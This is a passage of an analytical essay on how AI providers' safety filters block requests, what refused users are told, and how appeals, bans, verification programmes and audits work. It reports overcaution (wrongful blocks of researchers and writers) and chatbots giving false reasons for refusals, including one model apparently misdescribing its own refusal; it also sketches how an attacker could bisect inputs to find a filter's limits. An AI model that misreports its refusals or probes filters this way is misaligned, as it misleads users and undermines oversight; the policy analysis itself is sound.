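Anthropic's documentation is much more useful for `reasoning_extraction`. It lists typical causes, such as a form with a space for the model's private notes, and warns that the wording responsible may be in a tool description that the user never sees. It also suggests acceptable alternatives, such as asking for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. A developer can often find the fault from this general guidance. Anthropic could write similar guidance for the other categories, though guidance on weapons would have to be vaguer.

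Developers also decide how much of this their users see. People using another company's app may see neither the notice nor the label that Anthropic's own apps show. When later requests in a conversation go straight to the replacement model, the answers lack the marker that shows a handoff. The only signs of the replacement are then the model's name and an entry in the usage data. An app that shows the marker but not the name would notify users of the weaker model only once, even if that model answered the later requests too.

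OpenAI's notices give less information. Its help page for GPT-5.6 describes one message for a request that needs additional safety checks and another, "This content can't be shown", for one that fails them. OpenAI says neither message means it has decided that the user broke the rules. Some older versions mention "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", a subject the newer wording omits. The older message might alarm an innocent user, but it was easier to act on.

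The extra checks may happen either because the current request looks risky or because the account has recently sent many risky-looking requests. In the second case, OpenAI may check every request from the account for a while. A consultant who tested a client's network on Monday could therefore see the same message on Tuesday when asking about a spreadsheet formula. While the check runs, OpenAI may offer a faster, less capable model, but the user has to choose it.

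OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar ambiguity for developers. The error code `cyber_policy` can mean that OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to a model or, for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, that a filter stopped a single request. A revocation may last a week, while a blocked request might need only a small change. OpenAI's newer safety alerts, which also cover GPT-6 Astra, include a "customer-safe description" of what went wrong. OpenAI derives it from the type of error, so it can't contain anything specific to the request, and customers without data retention don't get it.

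The cloud services that let deployers adjust the filters tend to report more about why something was blocked. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* explains that a blocked request returns an error naming the category that triggered the block. Google's Gemini API gives safety as the reason an answer stopped, and can add ratings of how likely the text is to be harmful in each category. Deployers need this information to know which setting to change. They can't adjust the hacking and biology filters on Fable, so the provider has less reason to supply details.

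A company may tell ordinary users much less about a refusal than it tells developers. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused because of "blocked content", without identifying who had blocked it or why. El Touny guessed at three possible causes: a restriction by the developer, a fear of dangerous information, or the graphic images in the article. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. El Touny would have preferred a warning about graphic material, an age check, or a sentence about why the topic was sensitive.

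### Do reasons help attackers?

The main argument for telling refused users little is that an attacker who sees the triggering phrase knows what to disguise instead of having to guess. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain the hidden safeguards.

How much an attacker gains depends on what the notice reveals. One rough measure is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that a response can convey. A filter that only passes or blocks conveys at most one bit. If it also names one of five categories, there are six possible outcomes, so it conveys at most

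$$\log_2 6 \approx 2.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A request of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 different unbroken passages. Pointing to one of them could convey about 19 bits.

Knowing the category probably helps an attacker even less than this suggests. Someone who asks for help attacking a network already knows which filter stopped them. The pharmacist, who had no reason to expect a block, learns much more from being told the category. Disclosing the category but not the trigger therefore mostly benefits honest users, and Anthropic's API already does this. A provider could go slightly further and say whether the problem was in the message, an attached file or a search result. That would help the pharmacist more than it would help most attackers.

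Providers could also give fuller reasons to users they have verified. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programmes for security professionals and life science organisations, and OpenAI has similar ones. These programmes offer less restrictive access, but the same checks could justify showing a verified laboratory the passage that triggered a block. The provider would know who had received the information and could withdraw the privilege. A criminal might still steal a verified account, so showing the passage would be unwise for the most dangerous subjects.

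Attackers need many attempts, so a provider can slow them down without secrecy by limiting the number of requests, watching for repeated blocks or charging for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 412 tokens would cost about 0.4 cents, and 100,000 of them about $400. A serious attacker could easily afford that, so limits and bans probably matter more than the charge. Anthropic charges only for refusals in the biology, AI development and reasoning categories, where it measures few false positives, but a biologist the filter wrongly blocks still pays.

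The objection also looks weaker given the number of innocent users. In the earlier made-up example, withholding the reason would leave about 5,000 people guessing in order to hinder at most 95. That could be worthwhile for pathogens, but hardly for violent fiction. A provider should therefore vary the detail in its notices by category, just as it should vary its thresholds.

OpenAI gives refused users some general guidance. It advises people whose requests are allowed to narrow them, focus on defence or prevention, and leave out unnecessary details. It also warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. Attackers can read this guidance too, but OpenAI evidently thinks the benefit to legitimate users outweighs that risk.

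### Why the chatbot may give the wrong reason

Many refused users will ask the chatbot why, and its answer may be false. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* calls the filters "separate AI systems", so the main model didn't make the decision and may never receive the filter's score or category. If the filter stopped the prompt, the model may not have written anything.

When the pharmacist asks "Why did you refuse?", the model answers from the text of the conversation. Unless the provider has added the filter's decision to that text, the model can only make up a plausible reason. It might cite the length of the report or a nonexistent rule against discussing toxins. After a fallback, the question goes to a different model, which may correctly reply that it didn't refuse anything.

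El Touny's exchange with Copilot shows how hard it is for a user to judge whether the reason given for a refusal is accurate. Copilot declined the same request again some time later and, when pressed, gave a reason. El Touny thinks Copilot should have offered this explanation at the start. The reason may be close to the truth if the model wrote the refusal itself, but it could be a guess if a separate filter imposed the block. El Touny had no way to tell which had happened.

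A model can also misdescribe the cause of a refusal that it was trained to make and wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done this when the Oversight Board asked it to criticise Turkey's president.

A false reason can do more damage than no reason. The pharmacist might spend an hour converting the file to another format, give up on a subject that the provider allows, or complain about a rule that the provider never had. The notice should therefore come from software that reads the filter's record. A provider that wants the chatbot to discuss the block should give the model that record and train it to admit when it doesn't know more than the record shows.

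### How people react to refusals

In *“As an AI Language Model, I Cannot”*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) tested how users respond to different styles of refusal. They ran one study on requests that a model lacked the ability to fulfil and another on requests that a policy forbade. They compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with refusals that gave a factual explanation, gave an opinion about the request, or offered help with something else. Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate. They generally liked the offer of other help.

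Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses, varying the user's motive and the way the model responded. The model's response had a large effect on how participants felt, while the user's motive made almost no difference. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine language models the researchers examined rarely responded this way on their own.

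A filter can't write a partial answer. The nearest equivalent is to fall back to a weaker model, and these results suggest that users will mind this less than getting an error, at least if the weaker model is good enough for their purpose.

But both studies measured how people felt about a response, which is a poor guide to how much a provider should disclose. A friendly but false explanation could score well, and so could a silently weakened answer, because users wouldn't know that the provider had held anything back.

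## What can a user do about a wrongful block or ban?

To get an answer after a filter stops a request, even a user who knows the reason has to get around the filter, persuade the provider to reverse the decision, or qualify for a looser filter. The options differ a lot depending on whether the provider has blocked one answer or closed the whole account.

### What users could do in 2024

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, read the rules of 14 online AI tools run by US companies. They collected most of the rules in September 2024 and those of Meta AI and xAI in December. Seven of the tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, made both text and images. Five made only images, and two (Claude and You.com) made only text. The rules on moderation were spread across 44 web pages.

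All 14 tools had rules about what users must not do, but only five clearly described an appeal outside the courts. Most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked answers. Only three tools mentioned giving feedback on a questionable block. DreamStudio, an image generator, blurred pictures that its model classified as inappropriate and advised unhappy users to try a different prompt. Twelve of the tools still held users responsible for both what they typed and what the tool produced.

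The researchers also studied what users said on Reddit about the tools' moderation. In October 2024 they searched seven forums, covering six of the tools, for words such as "censor", "ban" and "appeal". They found 5,185 posts and kept 1,123 that discussed moderation in general or the moderation of creative work. They analysed a random sample of 130 of those posts and their 3,839 comments.

| What users complained about | Number of tools, out of six |
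|---|---|
| The filter ignored the creative context | 6 |
| It blocked harmless requests | 5 |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| The explanation was missing, vague or wrong | 5 |
| The rules themselves were unclear | 3 |
| Appeals were slow or achieved nothing | 3 |

The table counts tools, so a tool with one complaint counts the same as a tool with hundreds. People also rarely start a thread when a filter has caused them no trouble. The study is therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often. Users of three of the tools also praised the filters, for instance for preventing fake pornography, and the researchers saw examples on all six tools of malicious requests that the filters had stopped.

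Many of the examples involve pictures. The filter blocked one user's request for a "headshot", presumably because it treated the word as a reference to a shooting. Another user found that it blocked a wedding between Batman and Catwoman but allowed one between two other comic-book heroes.

The complaints about appeals apply to text as well. A user whom OpenAI had banned over image requests waited about five months to get the account back. On Midjourney, an image generator, a user who appealed against a blocked prompt got a message saying that, according to the "AI moderator", the prompt probably broke the rules. If the same kind of software reviews the appeal, it may repeat the mistake. A third user had stopped contacting support because it took too much time and effort.

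Wrongful blocks can also discourage people from making further requests. A former user of ChatGPT's image generator described thinking of something to try, then dropping the idea for fear of another warning. Courts worry about the same effect when officials license books.

### Getting an answer after a block

Someone with a blocked answer today can edit the request and retry, accept an answer from a weaker model, or send feedback.

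Editing is quickest when the user knows what triggered the filter. The pharmacist with the 40-page report doesn't, but could upload half of it. If that half passes, the problem is in the other half. By halving the suspect part each time, the pharmacist would find the page in about six attempts, if only one page triggers the filter. But an attacker would search for the filter's limits in much the same way. OpenAI may run extra checks on accounts that send many risky-looking requests, so an honest search could lead to more interruptions. Searching also uses up messages on plans that limit them, which one ChatGPT user in the study by Gao and colleagues complained about.

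If the subject itself triggers the filter, rewording the prompt may not help. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running overnight before a deadline, only for a biology filter to stop it. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. A virologist in Taiwan reports being blocked for asking whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus replicates. That question seems hard to ask without mentioning a virus and its replication.

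A fallback gives the user an answer at once, and it would probably have kept the overnight job running. But the answer comes from a weaker model, which can matter a great deal in research. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a software vendor's guide for life scientists, advises recording the exact model and every fallback. Otherwise a colleague who repeats the analysis may get a different result because a different model did part of the work.

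Feedback usually means clicking a thumbs-down button or filling in a short form. Nobody has to decide the case or reply, so it is not an appeal, though users can easily mistake it for one. The provider may use the feedback, along with thousands of other submissions, to improve the filter. In that case the pharmacist's complaint helps the next pharmacist, but the one who complained still has no summary of the report.

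An appeal against a single blocked answer can come too late to help, which is a practical reason to offer feedback instead. If a reviewer approves a novelist's request for a stabbing scene several days later, the novelist will probably have rephrased the request, used another chatbot or written the scene already. An appeal is mainly worthwhile if winning it changes how the filter treats the user's later requests.

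The nearest thing to such an appeal is open only to users who have already proved that they do legitimate security work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email sent to a customer in September, includes a form for reporting wrongful blocks. The customer should first check that they are using the approved account and that the activity isn't one Anthropic forbids to everyone. Staff will then "review the specific block". Anthropic doesn't promise in the email to reply, to meet a deadline or to reverse the block. In October, the programme's help page on wrongful blocks listed settings to check but didn't mention the form, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still offers it.

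OpenAI has a similar route for its approved security customers. If a filter blocks clearly defensive work, they can send the support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short description with secrets removed. At both companies, users who already have looser filters have the best chance of getting a person to look at a block.

### Appealing against a ban

An appeal makes more sense against a ban than a block, because the provider can restore the account. A banned Claude user logs in and fills out a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team looks into why the company closed the account. Someone disputing a warning has to send an email instead. If Anthropic has paused an organisation over unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review.

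OpenAI emails banned users a link for appeals, and those who can't get at the email can use a web form. The company asks for account numbers, an explanation and, if somebody else may have taken over the account, the dates and any charges the user doesn't recognise. The dates and charges could settle the case, since someone with a stolen password may have sent the forbidden requests.

Neither company's help page sets a deadline for a decision. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch and more email. Users the company has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to delete their account or export their data, including chat history, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

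Anthropic publishes the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines its reports for the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and adds the rates.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
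| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose by about as much, but reversals rose about 25-fold. About one in 31 appeals succeeded in late 2025, compared with about one in nine in early 2026. These rates are approximate because an appeal filed in June may concern a ban from May and be decided in July.

A user considering an appeal can't learn much about their chances from these numbers. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason, which include those for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve and for other breaches of its terms. Reviewers may restore accounts readily in one category and almost never in another. The totals also don't show whether reversals rose because Anthropic banned more innocent people or because it corrected more of its mistakes.

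Reviewing appeals takes a lot of work. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, about 46 people would have to work eight hours a day, including weekends. A company with too few reviewers has to either spend less time on each case or make users wait, and either way the user is unlikely to get a careful explanation.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's rates are typical. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, and a comparison with Google would need those totals from Google.

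Some users of OpenAI's forum describe bans caused by a software fault. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student reports losing access on June 5, 2026, along with conversations about code, papers and experiments. The student had read that others banned at about the same time had already regained their accounts and received an email admitting the mistake, but had no reply after days of appealing. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complains that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. A reply that appears to come from the support team confirms that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and invites anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

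The threads probably concern the same fault, and the only evidence of how OpenAI handled the appeals is what users reported. But a valid appeal could fail in this situation because a reviewer who doesn't know that the software deactivated the account by mistake has little reason to believe the user. A provider that finds such a fault should restore all the affected accounts itself, including those whose appeals it has already rejected, because it has the list of affected accounts and the users don't know they are on it.

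### Proving a legitimate purpose in advance

Under a verification programme, the user proves a legitimate purpose once and the provider then loosens the filters for later requests. This suits people who would otherwise face the same block every day. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is putting less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on checking who uses them. In April the company planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

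Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work. The main activities they cover include penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a network with its owner's permission to find weak points.

| Level | Who can apply | Examples of what it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
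| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show that it has been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Some activities are forbidden at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Anthropic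 warns approved users that they may still face wrongful blocks.

The September approval email covered basic penetration testing. On the newer models, such testing now requires Red Team Access, which freelance testers can't get, however good their record. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already use.

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. This is more useful than sending feedback, because somebody has to decide on the new application. But new evidence, such as a certificate that was missing the first time, won't overcome every refusal, because a firm can't change its country's laws. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), also from October, lists several possible reasons for refusal, including the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether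 it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access programme has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals must be at least 18 and can normally apply only for Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Blue alone reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red. An independent researcher who passes every check open to them can therefore still face the standard filter on OpenAI's best model. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model.

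Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The applicant must have authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI also asks about protection against misuse by insiders, such as background checks and a named person who monitors the risk. It can end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have a service agreement with the company. Members get more detailed answers on research that could be used for good or harm, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

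Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was invitation-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. In August, Anthropic was offering up to $50,000 in credits per research project, but the credits didn't exempt biologists and chemists from Fable's filters.

These rules shut out scientists who work from personal accounts. The Taiwanese virologist on OpenAI's forum pays for ChatGPT personally because the university has no budget for it, so there is no institutional account to apply from. An American doctoral student in immunology can't apply either, even though the department pays for the student's individual account and the student has already shown OpenAI an ID. Another researcher in the thread points out that scientists in Brazil and similar countries already have less equipment and computing power, and these restrictions add another barrier.

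Forum complaints aren't enough to tell how many scientists are in this position, but the rule clearly excludes them. OpenAI has a reason for this, since an institution can supervise its staff and has something to lose if one of them misuses the access, whereas a lone user with a real degree may still be dangerous. The doctoral student suggests a yearly check of background, transcripts or grants, and publications. That would establish expertise but not good intentions, and the most dangerous applicant might well have an excellent publication record. A compromise would be to let individuals unlock routine work, such as the question about acidity in infected cells, and reserve the most sensitive subjects for institutions. Anthropic and OpenAI already divide security work roughly like this.

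Verification works best when a filter's errors affect a profession with recognised credentials. A penetration tester can show a certificate and a contract. Many other users have no verification to apply for, because no document proves that somebody is writing a crime novel, and a beginner has no publications to show. A political exile who wants a protest flyer shouldn't have to give a company proof of identity.

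### Proving your age

ChatGPT estimates from a user's account and behaviour whether they are under 18 and gives apparent minors a more restricted service. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake by proving their age. If the system misclassified only 1% of adults, a service with 100 million adult users would wrongly restrict a million of them, so the correction has to be quick and mostly automatic.

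Mistaking an adult for a minor should be one of the easier errors to fix, because a date of birth settles the question. A reviewer deciding whether a violent scene breaks the rules has to interpret both the scene and the rules. One successful age check also removes the restrictions from all later conversations, which a successful appeal against a single block would not.

The drawback is privacy, because the adult has to attach proof of age to an account that may contain conversations about illness, sex or a failing marriage. Some will prefer the restricted version, and others may not have a suitable document. But OpenAI may deactivate an account if the user doesn't complete a required identity or age check. Users in Italy have 60 days to finish the age check, after which the company disables the account until they do.

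### Letting users set the filter

A provider could also let the user overrule the filter on the spot. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of California San Diego, were concerned about filters for offensive language, which raise more false alarms on African American English, on the joking insults that some gay communities use, and on words for identities. Such a filter may block a useful answer to "What is queer theory?"

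Most filters have one threshold, but this design has two. The software scores the two- and three-word phrases in an answer, after removing common words, and takes the highest score, $h$. It then follows this rule:

$$
\begin{cases}
h < h^{*} & \text{show the answer} \\
h^{*} \le h < h^{\max} & \text{ask the user} \\
h \ge h^{\max} & \text{block the answer}
\end{cases}
$$

The provider sets both thresholds, so the user cannot decide what happens to the highest-scoring answers. When an answer scores between the thresholds, the user sees the suspicious phrases and the categories they may fall into, such as insult or profanity, and chooses whether to read the answer. After reading it, the user can allow similar phrases in future, block them for the rest of the session, or decide later.

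The researchers recruited 30 volunteers and excluded three who failed an attention check, leaving 27. Each chatted about identity with two versions in random order, for up to ten minutes per version. One version had the two thresholds, set at 0.35 and 0.7, and the other blocked everything from 0.35 upwards.

Users who could choose to read a flagged answer did so every time. When asked whether to relax the filter for future messages, they agreed in 68% of cases, declined in about 15% and put off the decision in 17%. The filter triggered an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 times in the ordinary version. The average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

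The usability result could also have come from the new version being less strict, since the ordinary version blocked every answer in the middle range. A fixed filter with its threshold at 0.7 would have shown users those answers without asking, and they might have liked it just as much. Chien and colleagues would have needed to test that filter as a third version to find out whether the choice itself helped.

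Participants felt less able to change the chatbot's responses when they could choose whether to see an answer. Their agreement with two statements about this fell by 0.81 and 0.72 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect that the choice led people to expect more control than they got. Participants still couldn't decide what the model wrote, and in two conversations it kept replying in Chinese despite requests for English.

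This pilot study was small, and its volunteers came from groups at Google DeepMind interested in responsible AI, so they may have been unusually curious about what the filter was hiding. The researchers acknowledge that such volunteers offer little insight into the communities the design is meant to help.

Another problem is that the score, like Amazon's scale, measures confidence instead of severity. A user might never be able to unlock a mild swear word but could let through a vicious insult in coded language. A severity scale like Microsoft's would fit the user's choice better.

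User-set thresholds are suitable when the person who chooses the setting is also the person the answer might upset, as is often the case with swearing and gory fiction. They aren't suitable for requests for help with a pathogen, because the people at risk have no say in the setting and an attacker would choose the loosest one.

Gao and colleagues also favour filters that users can adjust for different tasks. To limit abuse, they suggest parental controls and restricting the option to people with no history of malicious use or attempts to get around the safeguards. A provider would have to check that history carefully. If it relied on the filter's own record, a crime novelist who had been wrongly blocked for years would look like a repeat offender and be refused the setting that could have prevented those blocks.

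## Do individual appeals make filtering fairer, or is auditing better?

A provider could correct that novelist's record after an appeal. It could also audit a sample of the filter's decisions every month and find the mistake without a complaint. An appeal corrects one decision for one person, whereas auditors measure how often the filter errs and look for the causes. Both take reviewers' time, and legal scholars disagree about which is the better use of it.

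### The case for appeals

American government agencies faced this problem long before AI companies did. By 2008 they were using software to end people's health benefits, pick out travellers as possible terrorists and name parents who supposedly owed child support. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes people who never heard about debts a computer wrongly assigned to them, and others whose notices barely explained why their benefits had stopped. Programmers had also changed the rules while turning them into code. Colorado's system, for example, asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. A provider can introduce similar distortions when it turns a written policy into training data for a classifier.

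Due process is the constitutional right to learn the government's reasons, and to answer them, when it threatens someone's life, liberty or property. A banned user can't invoke it against OpenAI because it doesn't bind private companies, but the reasons for it still apply. A hearing shows respect by letting people answer an accusation, and it can correct a mistake that matters a great deal to one person but hardly at all to anyone else. It can also bring in facts that the software never had, such as a contract showing that a company ordered the attack on its own network as a test.

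Human rights groups reach a similar position for different reasons. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) is a European Center for Not-for-Profit Law report on moderation by language models. It relies on the United Nations' principles for business, under which a company that causes harm should stop it and have a process for complaints. Wisniak would let a language model sort appeals but not decide them.

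Ranking Digital Rights' *Call for Feedback* (2023) proposed standards for scoring chatbot companies on whether they offer appeals against account restrictions, how long appeals take, what reasons users get and what share of appeals succeed. An early draft also covered appeals against single blocked answers. Such blocks usually do far less damage than a mistaken suspension, and Ranking Digital Rights dropped that part because most of them are unlikely to have much effect on anyone's rights.

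An appeal achieves little if the person who decides it trusts the computer too much. Citron calls this automation bias and suggests training reviewers to expect it and making them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's findings. Reviewers also need an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each automated step. A filter's audit trail would need to include at least its version, score and threshold, and the text it examined.

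Citron also shows why a court may refuse to look inside the software. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, American courts have weighed the cost of extra procedure against what the person stands to lose and how much the procedure would reduce the risk of error. Suppose an investigation costs $C$, has a chance $q$ of finding a fault, and would spare each affected person a loss of $L$. For one person, it is worthwhile only if

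$$qL > C.$$

But software repeats its mistakes, and once programmers have fixed a fault, the correction costs almost nothing to apply again. If the fault would affect $N$ people, the right comparison is

$$qNL > C.$$

In a hypothetical case, a $20,000 investigation with a 50% chance of success would not be worthwhile if it could only save one user $5. If the same fault affects 5,000 users a week, the investigation's expected savings exceed its cost in under two weeks. This is a good reason to investigate after an appeal, but also to look for faults before anyone appeals. Citron accepts this and argues that systematic quality control can partly replace hearings that automation has made ineffective.

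### Douek's objection

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that lawmakers and academics wrongly treat moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users appeal. As a result, they demand more rights for individual users. Douek wants rules aimed at the decisions a company makes before any particular case arises. For a chatbot, those decisions would include what data the classifier is trained on, where the provider sets its threshold, and whether a blocked request returns an error or goes to a weaker model.

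Large platforms make too many moderation decisions to get them all right. Douek told Hendrix (2022), on the podcast *The Sunday Show*, that Facebook had probably made about 300,000 decisions to remove content since their conversation began. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, asks what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error is preferable. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and mistakenly took down posts by volunteers who were making them. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeits. An appeal can restore one volunteer's post, but it doesn't settle which of these errors Facebook should prefer.

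Appeals also come mostly from people who think too much was blocked. Douek cited a report in which Meta's Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people who wanted their own content back as from people who wanted someone else's removed. There is no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removed content 20 times as often as it wrongly left content up. The imbalance is probably worse with a chatbot, because the only person who sees a harmful answer may be the one who asked for it, and that person won't complain that the filter missed it.

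Douek doubts that more explanations and more time for users to argue their case would make decisions more accurate, and sees little value in reconsidering a Facebook post six months later. About 42% of appeals against Meta's nudity decisions in late 2024 succeeded, which is some evidence against this view. But users appealed few of those decisions, and restoring a post does nothing to prevent later mistakes.

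Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that Douek has set up a false choice. Klonick first objects that the scholars Douek criticises had always described moderation as a system, a point that matters more to legal academics than to blocked users. Klonick's much stronger objection is that individual decisions are parts of the system, so understanding the system requires getting them right too. Klonick also fears that dismissing appeals as theatre could undo protections that campaigners spent years winning. Douek would also have a new government agency oversee the least visible parts of moderation, which is a much bigger step than making companies answer complaints.

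Douek's objection is convincing for single blocked answers, because reviewing them one by one would be expensive, usually come too late, and leave the filter unchanged. It is much weaker for bans. A student who has lost years of conversations is not helped by a fall in the provider's error rate to 2%. An audit can also miss mistakes that an appeal would correct. If a thief used the student's account to ask for malware, an auditor who rereads the messages will agree with the ban, because only the owner knows about the theft.

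### Why appeals don't measure error

A low number of reversals doesn't prove that a provider rarely makes mistakes. Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of the bans it made in the first half of 2026, but almost all the other banned users never appealed, so nobody reconsidered their cases.

Let $a$ be the share of bans that users appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $w$ the share of the remaining bans that are wrong. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the overall error rate is

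$$E = ar + (1-a)w.$$

For Anthropic, $a$ was about 3.5% and $r$ about 10.6%. If every unappealed ban was correct, then $w = 0$ and the error rate was about 0.4%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate was about 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts. The published figures don't determine $w$, and if it were 30%, the error rate would be about 29%.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Unchallenged bans may be more accurate than appealed ones, because someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts may abandon them without appealing, or less accurate, because an innocent person with a free account may open another one instead. In *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, an essay on European regulation, Keller (2022) notes that spammers and trolls file enormous numbers of groundless appeals. These lower the success rate of appeals without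 making the bans any more accurate. Keller adds that appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men, so a system that corrects only the mistakes people complain about may help those who need it least.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, an appeal success rate of 4.2%. The rate was 3.3% in late 2025 and 10.6% in early 2026. Applying these rates to all bans would give about 47,000 wrongful bans in late 2025 and 1.2 million in early 2026. Much of that increase could come from more generous reviewers or a different mix of bans.

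### Checking a random sample

A provider can measure its error rate by having people review a random sample of its decisions. In *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, the Trust & Safety Professional Association calls regular sampling a common way to measure quality. Keller suggests that reviewing random takedowns might produce fairer results than spending the same resources on appeals.

The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a provider expects about 5% of its bans to be wrong and wants an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. With $p$ as the expected error rate, $d$ as the margin and 1.96 as the standard multiplier for 95% confidence, it needs

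$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825.$$

The required sample size is nearly the same for 100,000 bans as for 11 million. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the sample would take about 304 hours in total, while reviewing Anthropic's appeals would have taken about 368 hours every day.

The provider doesn't know $p$ in advance, so it has to start with a guess. If half the decisions were wrong, the same precision would take about 9,600 cases. To measure both kinds of error in the filter itself, the provider needs separate samples of blocked and passed answers.

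Automation bias can distort an audit as easily as an appeal. If reviewers know that the filter blocked a request, they may look for a reason to agree. The provider should mix blocked and passed requests, hide the filter's decision, and have two people judge at least some cases independently. A blocked request may have no answer to review, in which case reviewers must judge only the request. Reviewers should also record how serious each error is. TSPA points out that banning someone who left a platform years ago does less harm than banning a company that depends on it every day.

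A sample large enough to estimate the overall rate of wrongful blocks may be too small to estimate the rate for a minority. If 1% of blocks concern requests in Thai, a sample of 1,825 will contain about 18 of them. If reviewers find that nine of those were wrongful, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. To narrow that range, the provider would have to sample extra blocked requests in Thai. The digital rights group EFF recommends regular audits for bias, especially in languages for which developers have little data, along with clear ways for users to get support.

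Audits can also find unfairness that no single appeal would reveal. If a chatbot refuses to make a flyer against the Thai king, the exile who asked for it sees just one refusal. The Oversight Board found the pattern of refusals only by sending the same request about many leaders.

The main drawback is privacy. A random sample of passed answers consists mostly of innocent conversations, and the people who had them didn't ask anyone to read them. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in what they write. A provider could ask users to volunteer, but volunteers wouldn't be a random sample either. And if a provider has agreed to keep none of a business's content, it can't sample that business's conversations later.

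### Finding rare missed harms

A random sample works badly for harms that rarely get through. In the made-up example of a million requests, the filter passed nearly 995,000, including five harmful ones. A sample of 1,825 passed requests would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the five. If the reviewers found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that the filter had missed fewer than about 1,600, which is 16 times the number of harmful requests in the example. To estimate the true figure to within half its value, they would need to sample about three million passed requests, more than the provider received.

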